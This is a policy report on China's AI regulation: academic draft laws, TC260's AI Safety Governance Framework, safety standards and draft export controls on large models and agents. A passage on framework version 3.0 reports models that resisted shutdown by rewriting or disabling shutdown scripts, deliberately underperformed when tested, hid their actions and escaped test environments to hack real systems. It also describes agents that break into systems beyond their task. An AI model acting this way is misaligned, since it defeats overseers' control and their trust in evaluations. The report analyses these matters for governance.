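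A company whose system is classified as critical AI would come under supervision but would not need permission to continue. It would have to register within seven working days of being notified, set up a security unit, name a responsible person, assess risks at least once a year and prepare for emergencies. Regulators could carry out random tests. Article 49 would require a licence only where another law or administrative regulation already does. Existing ministries would supervise AI in their own fields under a national coordination mechanism, with no new agency.

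Article 77 comes closer to a capability threshold. It applies to general-purpose AI, which the draft defines by its "broad cognitive capabilities". Developers must use value alignment (techniques to make a model's behaviour match human values), carry out regular safety assessments and report the results. The article doesn't specify what happens if the results are bad.

Article 95 could undo much of this, because it excludes AI scientific research and free, open-source AI from the whole law. Read literally, it would let a company train the most capable model in China and publish the weights for free without taking on any of the duties for critical AI. A laboratory might also describe a large training run as research. The exemption may be meant more narrowly, because Article 90 protects providers of open-source foundation models from shared liability for what others do with the models, which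 would be unnecessary if the law never applied to those providers. The government's October 2026 export proposal is less permissive and sorts open weights into three tiers.

| | Model AI Law, version 1.0 (2023) | Zhang Linghan's draft (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for the strictest duties | A place on the negative list, based on importance and possible harm | Sensitive uses, or a foundation model's compute, parameters and scale of use |
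| Numerical compute threshold | None | None |
| Licence for training | Yes, for anything on the list | Only if another law requires one |
| Who decides | A new National AI Office | Existing ministries, under a coordination mechanism |
| Open-source developers | No separate treatment | Outside the law if the AI is free and open-source |
| Largest fine | 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 4% of revenue | 50 million yuan or 5% of revenue |

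The Model Law would also give AI developers public computing resources, and Zhang's draft would give small companies affordable access to computing power. Both would allow China to retaliate against countries that discriminate against it in AI. So even the scholars who wanted permits for training expected the state to expand compute and compete with other countries.

### The drafts of 2025 and 2026

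Later proposals focus more on the burden on developers. An academic draft updated in 2025 recommended clearer fair-use rules for training open-source foundation models and stronger protection for AI services against infringement claims, according to MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025).

Scholars at Nanjing University published an "AI Basic Law" on 9 April 2026. It is 13 pages long, compared with about 30 for each of the earlier drafts, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). Chen Kun, the law's lead author, wants a short basic law alongside three more detailed laws on risk regulation, innovation and the public sector.

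The Nanjing draft sorts AI mainly by use. Article 25 prohibits some uses, including terrorism, the manipulation of minors and large-scale unlawful surveillance. Article 26 treats others as high-risk, such as AI in courts, hiring, finance and health care. It also covers systems whose capacity for mass dissemination, automated decisions or "social mobilization" could cause systemic risk. These are capabilities in a loose sense, but they are closer to the public influence that concerns the CAC than to the ability to carry out cyberattacks or design weapons. Both developers and providers would have duties. The newsletter's summary mentions no licence for training, no compute threshold and no exemption for open-source models, and the draft deliberately leaves the detail to later rules.

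Zhejiang University released the newest draft on 24 September 2026. The team cut it from 174 articles to 99 over nearly half a year and five rounds of revision, according to Red Star News' *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026). Scholars interviewed in 财新网's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) saw the draft as a response to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work, heavy costs for small firms and too many procedures before they can act. Requiring a permit for training would add another such procedure.

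Sun Xiaoxia, who presented the Zhejiang draft's thinking to Red Star News, traces AI risk to a mismatch between ability (能), intelligence (智) and task (事), and does not think the answer is simply to restrict AI. *中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal Twenty-First Century, develops the same idea. It warns that calls for early, strict and comprehensive regulation treat very different systems as one thing and base the rules on anxiety about risk. This approach could justify tight control of a very capable model in a dangerous setting, but it offers little support for a limit based on compute alone.

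### The dispute over prior permission

Zhou Hui again argued for strong prior control in a late 2025 academic essay, summarised by AI Safety in China. He says the current mix of principles, sector rules and low-ranking regulations leaves authority unclear and enforcement weak. He rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later, because the risks are systemic. A comprehensive law would cover AI's whole life cycle, including training.

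Zhou also wants a "safety valve" to follow such a law. The State Council could temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. He has in mind superintelligent systems that could threaten human survival. This power would burden the industry much less than licensing, because developers could carry on until the government intervened. But the government would have to find out about a dangerous training run in time, so the safety valve would work much better with a notice requirement like the EU's.

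The negative list can also be defended on commercial grounds. Wang Jun, who helped write the Model Law, argued that clear obligations improve the business environment and that public distrust holds the industry back. With a short list, companies would also know what they may do without asking permission. This benefit depends on the list staying short, and Mingli Shi warned that a broad or vague one could slow technical progress.

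Others favour early rules because of the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to control when it is new, but its risks become clear only once it is hard to control. *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (钟, 2026), an article from the prosecutors' newspaper, reports that several experts raised this dilemma. It describes an early consensus among scholars that China should set rules before harm occurs but should not attempt one all-embracing law. This consensus supports some prior control but does not settle whether it should be a permit, a notice or a standard.

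Zhi draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. He told Legal Daily that lawmakers must first understand how AI develops and how industries use it, and that a law covering everything would end up as empty principles. Over the next three to five years, he would move the existing rules on algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment into higher-ranking law. That would give registration a stronger legal basis but would not by itself extend it to training. He also wants legislation to support technological self-reliance and give companies room for trial and error.

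*人工智能立法* (徐 and 张, 2024), a study of what China could learn from the EU, calls for a clear safety floor but warns that treating too many questions as security matters would harm innovation. The implications for frontier training depend largely on whether officials think loss of control belongs below that floor. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT gave loss of control medium-to-low priority in November 2025 because it judged the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so that ranking may already be out of date.

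An agreement with Washington would address only some of these objections. If American companies faced the same limit, a permit requirement would be less likely to make Chinese laboratories fall behind. But the agreement would not resolve the companies' complaints about paperwork or Zhi's doubts about whether lawmakers understand the technology. A narrow rule covering a few very large training runs would probably meet less resistance than a long negative list.

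Scholars are still divided on whether China should have a comprehensive AI law. *人工智能法* (杨, 张 and colleagues, 2024), a symposium that included the lead drafters of both early texts, described faster legislation as the mainstream academic view. By late 2025, Zhou Hui acknowledged that there was no consensus on whether such a law was needed.

He and Zhang now agree on some points about frontier models. In a 2025 *Science* article written with colleagues from universities and companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek, they said China's exemptions for research and open-source models had helped innovation, as AI Safety in China reports. They also called for "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because of the possibility of extreme misuse, and urged Chinese developers to provide better evidence that their models are safe.

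## The AI Safety Governance Framework and safety standards

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is the fullest account of what regulators think could go wrong with AI. Companies do not have to follow it. TC260 published the first version in September 2024 and has issued a new one every September since. Each version describes the risks of AI, matches them with countermeasures, and gives safety guidelines for developers and users.

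TC260 prepared version 3.0 of the framework under the CAC's guidance, together with the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's data and technology centre, companies and research institutes, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The acknowledgements of version 2.0 include Alibaba and Huawei, as Sheehan and Singer (2025) note in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. The framework is therefore probably a fair guide to what officials and large companies can agree on.

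### Loss of control and misuse in the three versions

The first version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those arising from its use. It raised the possibility that AI would become autonomous and try to seize control from humans, as China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) noted. It also covered the danger that AI would help people gain knowledge of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* likens this version to a declaration of principles and the second to an instruction manual.

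Version 2.0 contained more than 30 measures for different stages of a system's life, some of which addressed extreme risks. Developers were to keep sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training. This would help, but TC260 also warned that terrorists might get such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers. To prevent this, a developer would also have to control what the model can search and which requests it refuses.

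To guard against loss of control, version 2.0 recommended that humans keep the final decision at critical stages, and suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important updates. Sheehan and Singer call the document the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, but its only countermeasure for those risks was to assess more carefully how flaws spread from a base model to the products built on it.

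Some of these dangers had appeared in practice by the time TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026. The framework cites industry reports of models that refused to stop when a user told them to, and rewrote or disabled the script meant to shut them down. According to these reports, other models recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Some also exploited flaws in a test environment to improve their scores, broke out of it and hacked real systems.

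These reports show a weakness in the 2025 advice, because a circuit breaker is of little use if the model can edit it. It would have to be somewhere the model cannot access. The reports about tests are as much of a problem for a government that wants to regulate by capability. A model that hides its abilities could test below a capability threshold, though its training compute is harder for it to disguise.

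In Version 3.0, TC260 pays particular attention to agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. It distinguishes criminals who use AI to attack computers from agents that attack on their own. An agent with a legitimate task might overstep its rules and break into another system without being told to. TC260 says that in a severe case this could cause widespread security incidents without warning.

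In the preface, TC260 sees a "self-accelerating" trend in AI, in which models learn and improve themselves recursively, and calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed human control. In the principles that follow, it calls for timely action against risks to human survival and for research into shared norms on catastrophic risk. It also makes AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), so it evidently does not treat the warning as a reason to slow down.

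| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes of risk | Inherent; application | Inherent; application; derivative, such as effects on jobs and ethics | The same three |
| Factors named for grading risk | No detailed system | Level of intelligence, nature of application, scale of application | Application scenario, level of intelligence, scale of application |
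| Loss of control | AI might try to seize control | Human final decision; circuit breakers | Reported cases of models resisting shutdown; monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| Weapons and cyberattack | Access to weapons knowledge | Weapons data kept out of training | Agents that carry out cyberattacks on their own |

### Grading by use and intelligence

The three factors in version 3.0 are essentially where people use an AI system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. The wording allows other factors, but TC260 does not name compute or parameter count. "Level of intelligence" is the closest to a capability threshold, and "scale of application" resembles the user counts in the rule on AI companions.

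The way an assessor combines these three factors can greatly affect a frontier model's grade. A very capable model that a laboratory keeps in-house would rate highly only on level of intelligence, so averaging the factors might give it a modest grade. Grading by the highest factor would avoid this and suits frontier risk better, because a model can break out of a test environment before it has any customers.

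Version 1.0 came closer to a compute test. In it, TC260 recommended in 2024 that the authorities register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities passed a certain threshold, but it gave no figure. Chinese officials therefore knew of the idea of registration by compute well before the export proposal of October 2026, but they have not made it a rule for domestic training.

Parts of the framework apply during training. Version 3.0 has separate guidelines for research and development, and the risks it lists include poor alignment during training, poisoned data, data of unclear origin and attackers who hijack a training run. Companies should build safety into every step from design to retirement, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). None of these points depends on the amount of compute, and they make sense for small models as well as very large ones.

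### How a recommendation becomes a duty

Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, describes version 3.0 as a benchmark that regulators may follow, though it is not mandatory (China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026)). For a company, it usually matters more whether a recommendation is written into a standard. TC260 plans the standards it needs, and its working groups draft them with companies and state institutes. Most of these national standards are still recommendations, but they gain force when a regulator relies on them, as with registration, or when a public body requires its suppliers to comply.

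The early steps can be quick. TC260 had a draft plan for AI safety standards four months after version 1.0 of the framework, and standards on labelling AI-generated content took effect about a year after it. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on classifying and grading risk. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding tools much faster than the United States would do the same with its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework.

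TC260's working group on AI safety standards discussed 16 proposed national standards in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May 2026. More than 350 representatives of over 200 organisations attended, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). None of the proposals is binding at this stage, and most of those adopted will probably become recommended standards.

With a standard on risk grading, for example, the banking regulator might tell banks to have any model above a certain grade tested before they use it, or a ministry might put the same condition in its tenders. The standard would still be officially voluntary, but a laboratory that wanted those customers would have to comply. Version 2.0 of the framework encouraged this by calling on sector regulators to adapt the grading system to their fields.

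In January 2026 TC260's secretariat circulated a draft practice guide on the security of AI applications. Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and other technology companies helped draft it, as did two of the largest state banks and data or information centres that serve the health, education and emergency authorities. The banks and centres use AI or advise those who regulate its use. Their requirements would reach a laboratory through its customers, so a company that trained a model only for itself would not face them.

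It is also unclear whether technical standards will cover the most serious risks in the framework. Plans for standards included frontier risks by early 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). But *AI Safety in China* reported that TC260's guideline on responding to AI emergencies, written later that year, graded incidents without explicitly addressing frontier risks. The standards that have advanced furthest, on labelling and on the security assessment for registration, deal mostly with content.

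The reasons for this are technical as well as political. A standard needs a test that different assessors can repeat, and counting unacceptable answers is much easier than measuring whether a model would resist shutdown. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, acknowledged in September that China still lacked regular professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. According to 央广网, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. This could work well for frontier models if the third parties had access to them before release.

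Early access to frontier models currently seems to depend on the developers' cooperation. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo says that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, has perhaps the best technical ability in China to evaluate frontier models. However, he found little public evidence that it has legal authority to demand early access to models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek. The laboratory also develops its own frontier models, so its competitors might reasonably hesitate to hand theirs over.

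### A benchmark, a minister and the agent rules

In July 2026 a research centre under the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark for generative AI. Its six dimensions are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The benchmark will use automated stress tests and human oversight to look for false answers, data leaks and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards).

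The benchmark is meant to cover 31 risks in five categories. The security assessment standard for registration also has 31 risks in five groups, so the research centre most likely reused that list. If so, the benchmark would test existing concerns more thoroughly but would not add separate categories for cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. The work on jailbreaks would still be useful against misuse, because a criminal who wants help with malware usually has to get past a refusal first.

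The state security minister, Chen Yixin, called for broader controls in an article for a CAC magazine that autumn. He wanted China to quickly create a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, including a platform to monitor them and give early warning. He also wanted faster legislation on AI research and development as well as on its use, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). A law on development could cover models that a laboratory never releases, which the Interim Measures do not.

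Chen's reasons were mainly those of a security service. He warned that hostile forces use generative AI to spread political rumours, which he called a direct threat to China's "political, institutional and ideological security". He said that foreign spies use it to collect secrets, and that Chinese users leak sensitive data by entering it into foreign AI products. He also said AI makes it easier to find software flaws and attack critical infrastructure. The security ministry therefore has its own reasons to care about cyberattack, which is a frontier risk, but China Daily's account of the article does not mention AI escaping human control.

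China's 2026 rules on agents come closest to a test of model size, because their strongest measures apply only to models with "huge parameter scales" and many users. But the rules give no number for "huge", and parameter count is a poor substitute for training compute. As in Zhang's draft law, the reference to users might also exclude a huge model that a company keeps in-house. The agent rules are therefore weak evidence that Beijing is ready to restrict training by size.

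The CAC, whose main concern had been online content, has moved closer to the concerns of frontier safety researchers. According to a September 2026 headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the regulator had flagged risks from loss of control and from the combination of AI and biology. Both are among the risks that the registration tests leave out.

### What Chinese regulators mean by "safety"

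The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety and security, and officials have often used it to mean public order. In Version 3.0, TC260 lists both models that deceive their testers and foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips as risks to *anquan*. A Chinese official and an American safety researcher could therefore agree that AI safety is urgent while meaning different things by it.

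Alvin Wang Graylin and Triolo visited the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 and came away with different impressions of what officials mean by "safety". Graylin's contacts close to the regulators told him that in practice it means security and control of information. He found that laboratories mostly treat it as compliance and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. Triolo agreed that *anquan* has usually meant public safety and social stability, but thought this was beginning to change.

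Triolo's best evidence is a speech at the same conference in which President Xi Jinping said that China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". This was Xi's first known reference to loss of control over AI in particular, according to DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo on China's willingness to cooperate, quotes the line at the top. MIRI, an American research institute, wants an international halt to frontier development and chose its quotations to make an encouraging case, but Xi said this publicly and in a prominent setting.

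Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and two months later TC260 copied the list almost word for word into the principles of version 3.0. TC260 probably influenced Xi too, since he spoke of "inherent" and "derivative" risks, terms it had already used for its classes of risk in 2025. DigiChina sees this wording as a possible sign that Xi worries about flaws in the models themselves, though it remains unclear whether China's leaders share the concerns of alignment researchers abroad.

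China's national emergency plan of 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The essay *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* infers that officials think AI could plausibly cause mass casualties soon. They might, but the category could equally cover an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down hospitals for a day. The tests that state-affiliated experts choose to run are somewhat better evidence of official concern. In late 2025 the think tank CAICT evaluated coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to AI Safety in China.

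Graylin's reading fits better with what officials check. The registration tests assess the content of answers, and the industry ministry's benchmark has much the same focus. Companies respond to the tests they have to pass, so it is not surprising that he found little interest in loss of control at the laboratories. But his evidence comes from private conversations during one week in July, before the CAC's warning and version 3.0.

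Beijing now appears to take catastrophic risk seriously in speeches, expert work and planning, but its enforcement still mostly concerns information. A national standard that required testing whether models can help with cyberattacks or pathogens would be much stronger evidence of change than a fourth version of the framework, as would a legal right for evaluators to examine unreleased models.

Even then, taking the risk seriously would not necessarily make Beijing willing to limit training. Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). If they believe that monitoring, emergency plans and good engineering can keep a model under control, they have little reason to stop a laboratory from training a larger one.

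This affects what foreign governments can usefully propose. Graylin expects proposals about loss of control to get little support in Beijing and sees better prospects for joint work against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI. He may be too pessimistic about loss of control, since version 3.0 of the framework names agents that go out of control as a prominent risk and calls for an international consensus on it. But a Chinese negotiator could accept that wording and offer shared tests and incident reports without agreeing to any limit on compute.

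## The October 2026 draft export controls on large models

China's first numerical compute threshold for AI is in a draft export rule. On 16 October 2026, a month after version 3.0 of the safety framework, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology published *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48, which proposed requiring licences to export the most advanced large models and the technology behind them. The announcement would not limit the size of models that companies can train in China or require companies to disclose that they have trained them.

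### A draft list and a duty already in force

Chinese headlines about an "AI ban" conflated a proposal with a rule already in force. The proposal would add 40 technologies to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The public had until 15 November to comment. The rule has required companies since 16 October to register with MOFCOM before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and it applies until the revised catalogue takes effect.

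Finalizing the October 2026 draft could take a while. The ministries published the draft of an earlier large revision in December 2022 and the final text a year later, according to Covington's *China Revises Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023). The final text had 134 entries, 24 prohibited and 110 restricted, according to the accounting firm KPMG's *中国商务部修订出口管制技术目录* (2024). In July 2025 the ministries added battery-making technologies. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* reads that addition as a sign that China is confident of leading the world in them. The AI thresholds in the October draft may differ from the final ones.

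Export registration applies when a company transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. MOFCOM can add other situations by notice. Registration also applies to exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October. The company provides its own details and the recipient's, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected value of the deal. The announcement sets no waiting period and gives no grounds for refusing a registration, so on paper the process is closer to notification than to licensing.

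MOFCOM leaves companies to judge whether their technology is on the list, according to a ministry spokesperson (*商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). A laboratory that wants to send a large closed model abroad therefore already has a legal reason to work out whether it used more than 10^26 FLOP in training. But training compute is not among the main items that companies must register under the announcement, so the ministry may learn that a model is on the list without learning how much compute was used to train it.

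The interim duty is the same for technologies the ministries plan to ban and those they plan to restrict, so in principle a company could still register and export something that the final catalogue will prohibit. Relying on this would be rash, because the ministry would learn from the registration what the company was about to do. The spokesperson said the system's purposes include guarding against potential export risks and learning how much demand there is for these exports.

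### Applying for an export licence

If the ministries adopt the draft unchanged, 14 of the 40 technologies will be prohibited and 26 restricted. Exporters may not export prohibited technologies and must get a licence before exporting restricted ones. China has a separate licence for "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. *輸出禁止・輸出制限技術目録の改正* (2025), from the Japanese trade agency JETRO, compares the two licences.

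Suppose a Beijing laboratory wants to install a restricted closed model on the servers of a bank in the Gulf. Under China's Regulations on the Administration of Technology Import and Export, the laboratory applies to the commerce authorities, and MOFCOM and the science ministry have 30 working days to review the application. If they approve it, the laboratory receives a letter of intent, and only then may it hold substantive negotiations with the bank and sign a contract. It submits the signed contract with a list of the technical material it will hand over, and the authorities have another 15 working days to check these papers. If they are satisfied, they issue the licence, and the contract takes effect that day.

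The two reviews can take nine weeks in total, not counting the negotiations. Registering a chatbot in Beijing takes about as long, but the timing here is more awkward because the foreign customer has to wait for a Chinese ministry before serious talks can begin. An American or European competitor could use those weeks to sell the customer another product.

The draft also provides for an "automatic licence" (自动许可) in some situations. The spokesperson said this would "basically" allow companies to export as soon as they file. The ministry would still have a record of each export and could presumably make the procedure slower or stricter later.

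### Three tests for a large model

The reported tests for the core technology of a large model are in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in the Guangzhou magazine Nanfengchuang. A model is restricted if it meets any one of them:

- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capability ranks among the top ten in the world.

A model could also fall under the controls because of the data used to train it. Chinese law has a category of "important data", whose misuse could endanger national security or the public interest, and a narrower category of "core data". A model trained on important data and then offered as a service would be restricted, and one trained on core data would be prohibited. These rules apply regardless of the model's size, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by China's state broadcaster.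 A small medical model could therefore be harder to export than a large chatbot.

The compute and parameter tests can give opposite answers. Take a mixture-of-experts model with 50 billion active parameters, trained on 50 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, its training compute is

6 × (50 × 10^9) × (50 × 10^12) = 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP

This is only 15% of the compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which the laboratory would reach only by training the same model on about 333 trillion tokens. But if the model has 2.1 trillion total parameters, it is restricted anyway, because the parameter test includes parameters that are inactive for a given token. Conversely, a model with 500 billion parameters, all of them active, would exceed the compute threshold after about 33 trillion tokens, even though it has only a quarter of the parameters needed for the other test.

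A model's total parameter count is a poor guide to what it can do, but officials can check it easily. Anyone with access to the weights can count the parameters in minutes, whereas officials given a compute figure must go through training logs or trust the developer. Many Chinese laboratories now build models with very large parameter totals but only a small share active for each token, so the parameter test will probably catch more Chinese models than the compute test, at least at first.

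The ranking test is a rough capability threshold, with the advantage that it moves with the frontier. The two fixed numbers will stay the same unless the ministries raise them, though the spokesperson did promise to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. However, the test depends heavily on who does the ranking, because different leaderboards put models in different orders. If the ministries count every version that American companies release, those versions could fill most of the top ten, whereas counting one model per company would leave room for several Chinese ones. A model could also drop out of the controls without becoming any less dangerous, because a competitor in California released a better one.

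### Kimi K3, MiniMax M4 and their competitors

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 meets at least the size test, which is enough for it to be restricted under the draft. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and independent evaluators ranked it third among all model families on several composite benchmarks when Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026, according to *China: AI's open weights and closed doors* (2026) by the risk consultancy AKE. Its ranking may have fallen since then.

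K3 probably falls well short of the compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If it has the same share of active parameters as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, about 3%, it uses some 86 billion for each token. Training it on 50 trillion tokens would then take about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. To reach the threshold with that much data, K3 would need about 333 billion active parameters, or 12% of its total. These figures are illustrative and based on another company's design, so K3's training could have used much more compute.

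K3 meets the parameter test, but the controls would not cover it because Moonshot has already published its weights. The draft catalogue excludes technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. The controls would matter for an unpublished successor, or perhaps for unpublished methods that Moonshot used to train K3.

Nanfengchuang applies the tests to several other models. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 both have more than 2 trillion parameters. The controls would cover ERNIE 5.0, which is closed, but not the open version of Qwen3.8-Max. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is below the parameter threshold and, by the usual estimate, the compute threshold. But the magazine ranks it in the global top ten, which would bring it under the controls if DeepSeek had not already published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use them.

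MiniMax M4 is harder to classify because reliable figures for its size and training compute are lacking. Either a total of 2 trillion parameters or a place in the top ten would be enough to restrict it. If neither applied, its status would depend on its training compute or training data, which outsiders cannot easily check. MiniMax has completed an export registration since October, but this does not establish that M4 is restricted, because the reports do not name the model and a cautious company might register one that was below every threshold.

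### Agents, cyberattack tools and computing clusters

The entries on agents contain more detailed capability thresholds than anything in China's domestic AI rules. According to Nanfengchuang, an agent technology would be restricted if it reached any of these levels:

| Ability | Reported level |
|---|---|
| Planning | Breaks a task into at least 20 linked steps, with 80% accuracy in dividing up the task and 90% success on the steps |
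| Teamwork | Coordinates at least 60 agents at once, with 85% consistency and no more than twice the time a single agent needs |
| Use of tools | Works with at least 200 outside tools, choosing the right one 90% of the time and succeeding 90% of the time when it combines three or more kinds |

A separate entry covers agents that make very fast decisions in changing conditions. To be restricted, a system must either plan at least 20 steps deep or run at least ten agents, control at least ten units with a delay of no more than 200 milliseconds, and beat 90% of humans in standard games. The magazine connects this entry with military uses, but notes that the software behind Tencent's and NetEase's game-playing systems might also qualify.

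These numbers are difficult to apply without an agreed test. The same agent might complete 90% of the steps in a simple office task and 40% in a difficult programming task. Twenty steps is also not many for a coding agent, which can easily run that many commands while fixing one bug. If the ministries kept the numbers but did not specify the tasks, a company could choose easy or hard ones to get the result it wanted.

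For agents, the ministries would also consider who the user is. A high-performing agent built specifically or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work would move from the restricted list to the prohibited one.

Two entries on cyberattacks come closest to the concerns of frontier safety researchers. The draft would prohibit the export of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and vary it to avoid detection, and restrict technology that uses AI to help find software vulnerabilities. The lighter treatment of the second makes sense because defenders need to find vulnerabilities too. It is less clear how the entries apply to a general-purpose model that can do both. An official could read the malware entry as covering only specialised tools, or as covering any sufficiently capable model without safeguards.

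The entries on computing clusters cover technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI accelerator cards, including fast connections between chips, methods to keep a training run going when hardware fails, and ways to combine different kinds of chip. A Chinese company would need a licence to sell a Gulf customer the complete plans for such a cluster, or the source code of the software that manages it. The draft also covers design technology for advanced processors and memory chips, though not the finished chips. The government's only stated concern with these clusters is the export of the know-how, and it continues to encourage companies to build them in China.

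### Open weights, APIs and the first registrations

MOFCOM's test for an export is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A foreign customer who uses a Chinese model through an API never receives the weights. The spokesperson therefore said the controls would not cover API access, and also excluded apps, websites, online software services and light versions of a model that run on a user's own device.

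Publishing open weights counts as an export. The spokesperson listed open-sourcing AI technology among the exports that would get an automatic licence, and only exports would need a licence. The interim rules also support this reading, because an open licence permits use by anyone in any country, which fits the announcement's category of licensing Chinese technology for use abroad.

The draft therefore treats open weights in three tiers. Weights that are already public are outside the controls. A company that wants to publish a new restricted model would get an automatic licence. A model on the prohibited list, such as one trained on core data, presumably could not be published, because the automatic licence is unlikely to cover technology that no one may export. Each new version would count as a new export, so the ministry would learn of every major open release before or as it happened.

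| What a Chinese company does with a model above a threshold | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Serves foreign users through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| Puts a light version on devices abroad | Outside the controls |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
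| Sells the underlying intellectual property abroad | Ordinary licence |

The first known cases are DeepSeek and MiniMax. Yuyuan Tantian, an account that speaks for the state broadcaster, reported on 23 October that both had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing within a week of the announcement. This is good evidence that officials apply export registration to open models and were not using it to delay releases that month. It is weaker evidence of how they will treat a model that worries them. The account was writing to reassure companies and foreign readers, and its report omitted how long each registration took, what the companies disclosed and whether any other company's registration had failed.

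The automatic licence makes the rules oddly lenient on open release. A company faces a nine-week procedure if it sells one copy of its model to a bank, which might guard it carefully, but almost none if it gives the same model to everyone in the world. Once the weights are public, no ministry can recall them, and users can remove the developer's safeguards. Yuyuan Tantian argues that openness also spreads the ability to manage these risks, since testing a model costs far less than training one and researchers anywhere can examine open weights. That is a reasonable argument for letting outsiders look for flaws, but their testing does not help much if it shows, a month after release, that the model is very good at attacking power grids.

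### From closed meetings to a draft

The draft was milder than some of the options officials had discussed that summer. Since June, MOFCOM had led private talks about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, both open and closed, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The NDRC took part, as did companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Officials had decided nothing at that stage.

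An unofficial proposal by Chen Bing, from a round table of legal scholars, had three tiers for open weights, ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The October draft also has tiers, but a model or agent goes on the prohibited list only if it involves sensitive data or a sensitive use. Even a top-ten model gets an automatic licence if its developer publishes it.

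Companies seem to have influenced the draft a good deal. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, two lawyers from the Dacheng firm in Beijing who took part in the discussions, told Yuyuan Tantian that officials kept adjusting the technical criteria as the industry developed. The published text reflected many of the concerns that companies had raised in meetings, and the spokesperson also said that the ministries had listened to major companies. It is hard to know which clauses changed as a result, but Chinese laboratories would have most wanted the exclusion of APIs and the automatic licence for open weights. The 2023 revision of the Interim Measures took a similar course.

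Meta's attempt to buy Manus probably explains why a change of owner is on the list. Manus, a Chinese start-up known for its AI agent, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, Meta announced that it would buy the company for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks, the NDRC's office for reviewing foreign investment prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it would remain independent. According to Nanfengchuang, the case played an important role in shaping the export controls. Officials stopped the sale only after a long public dispute, and a published list of technologies would let them intervene before staff and code leave China.

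### The American rule of January 2025

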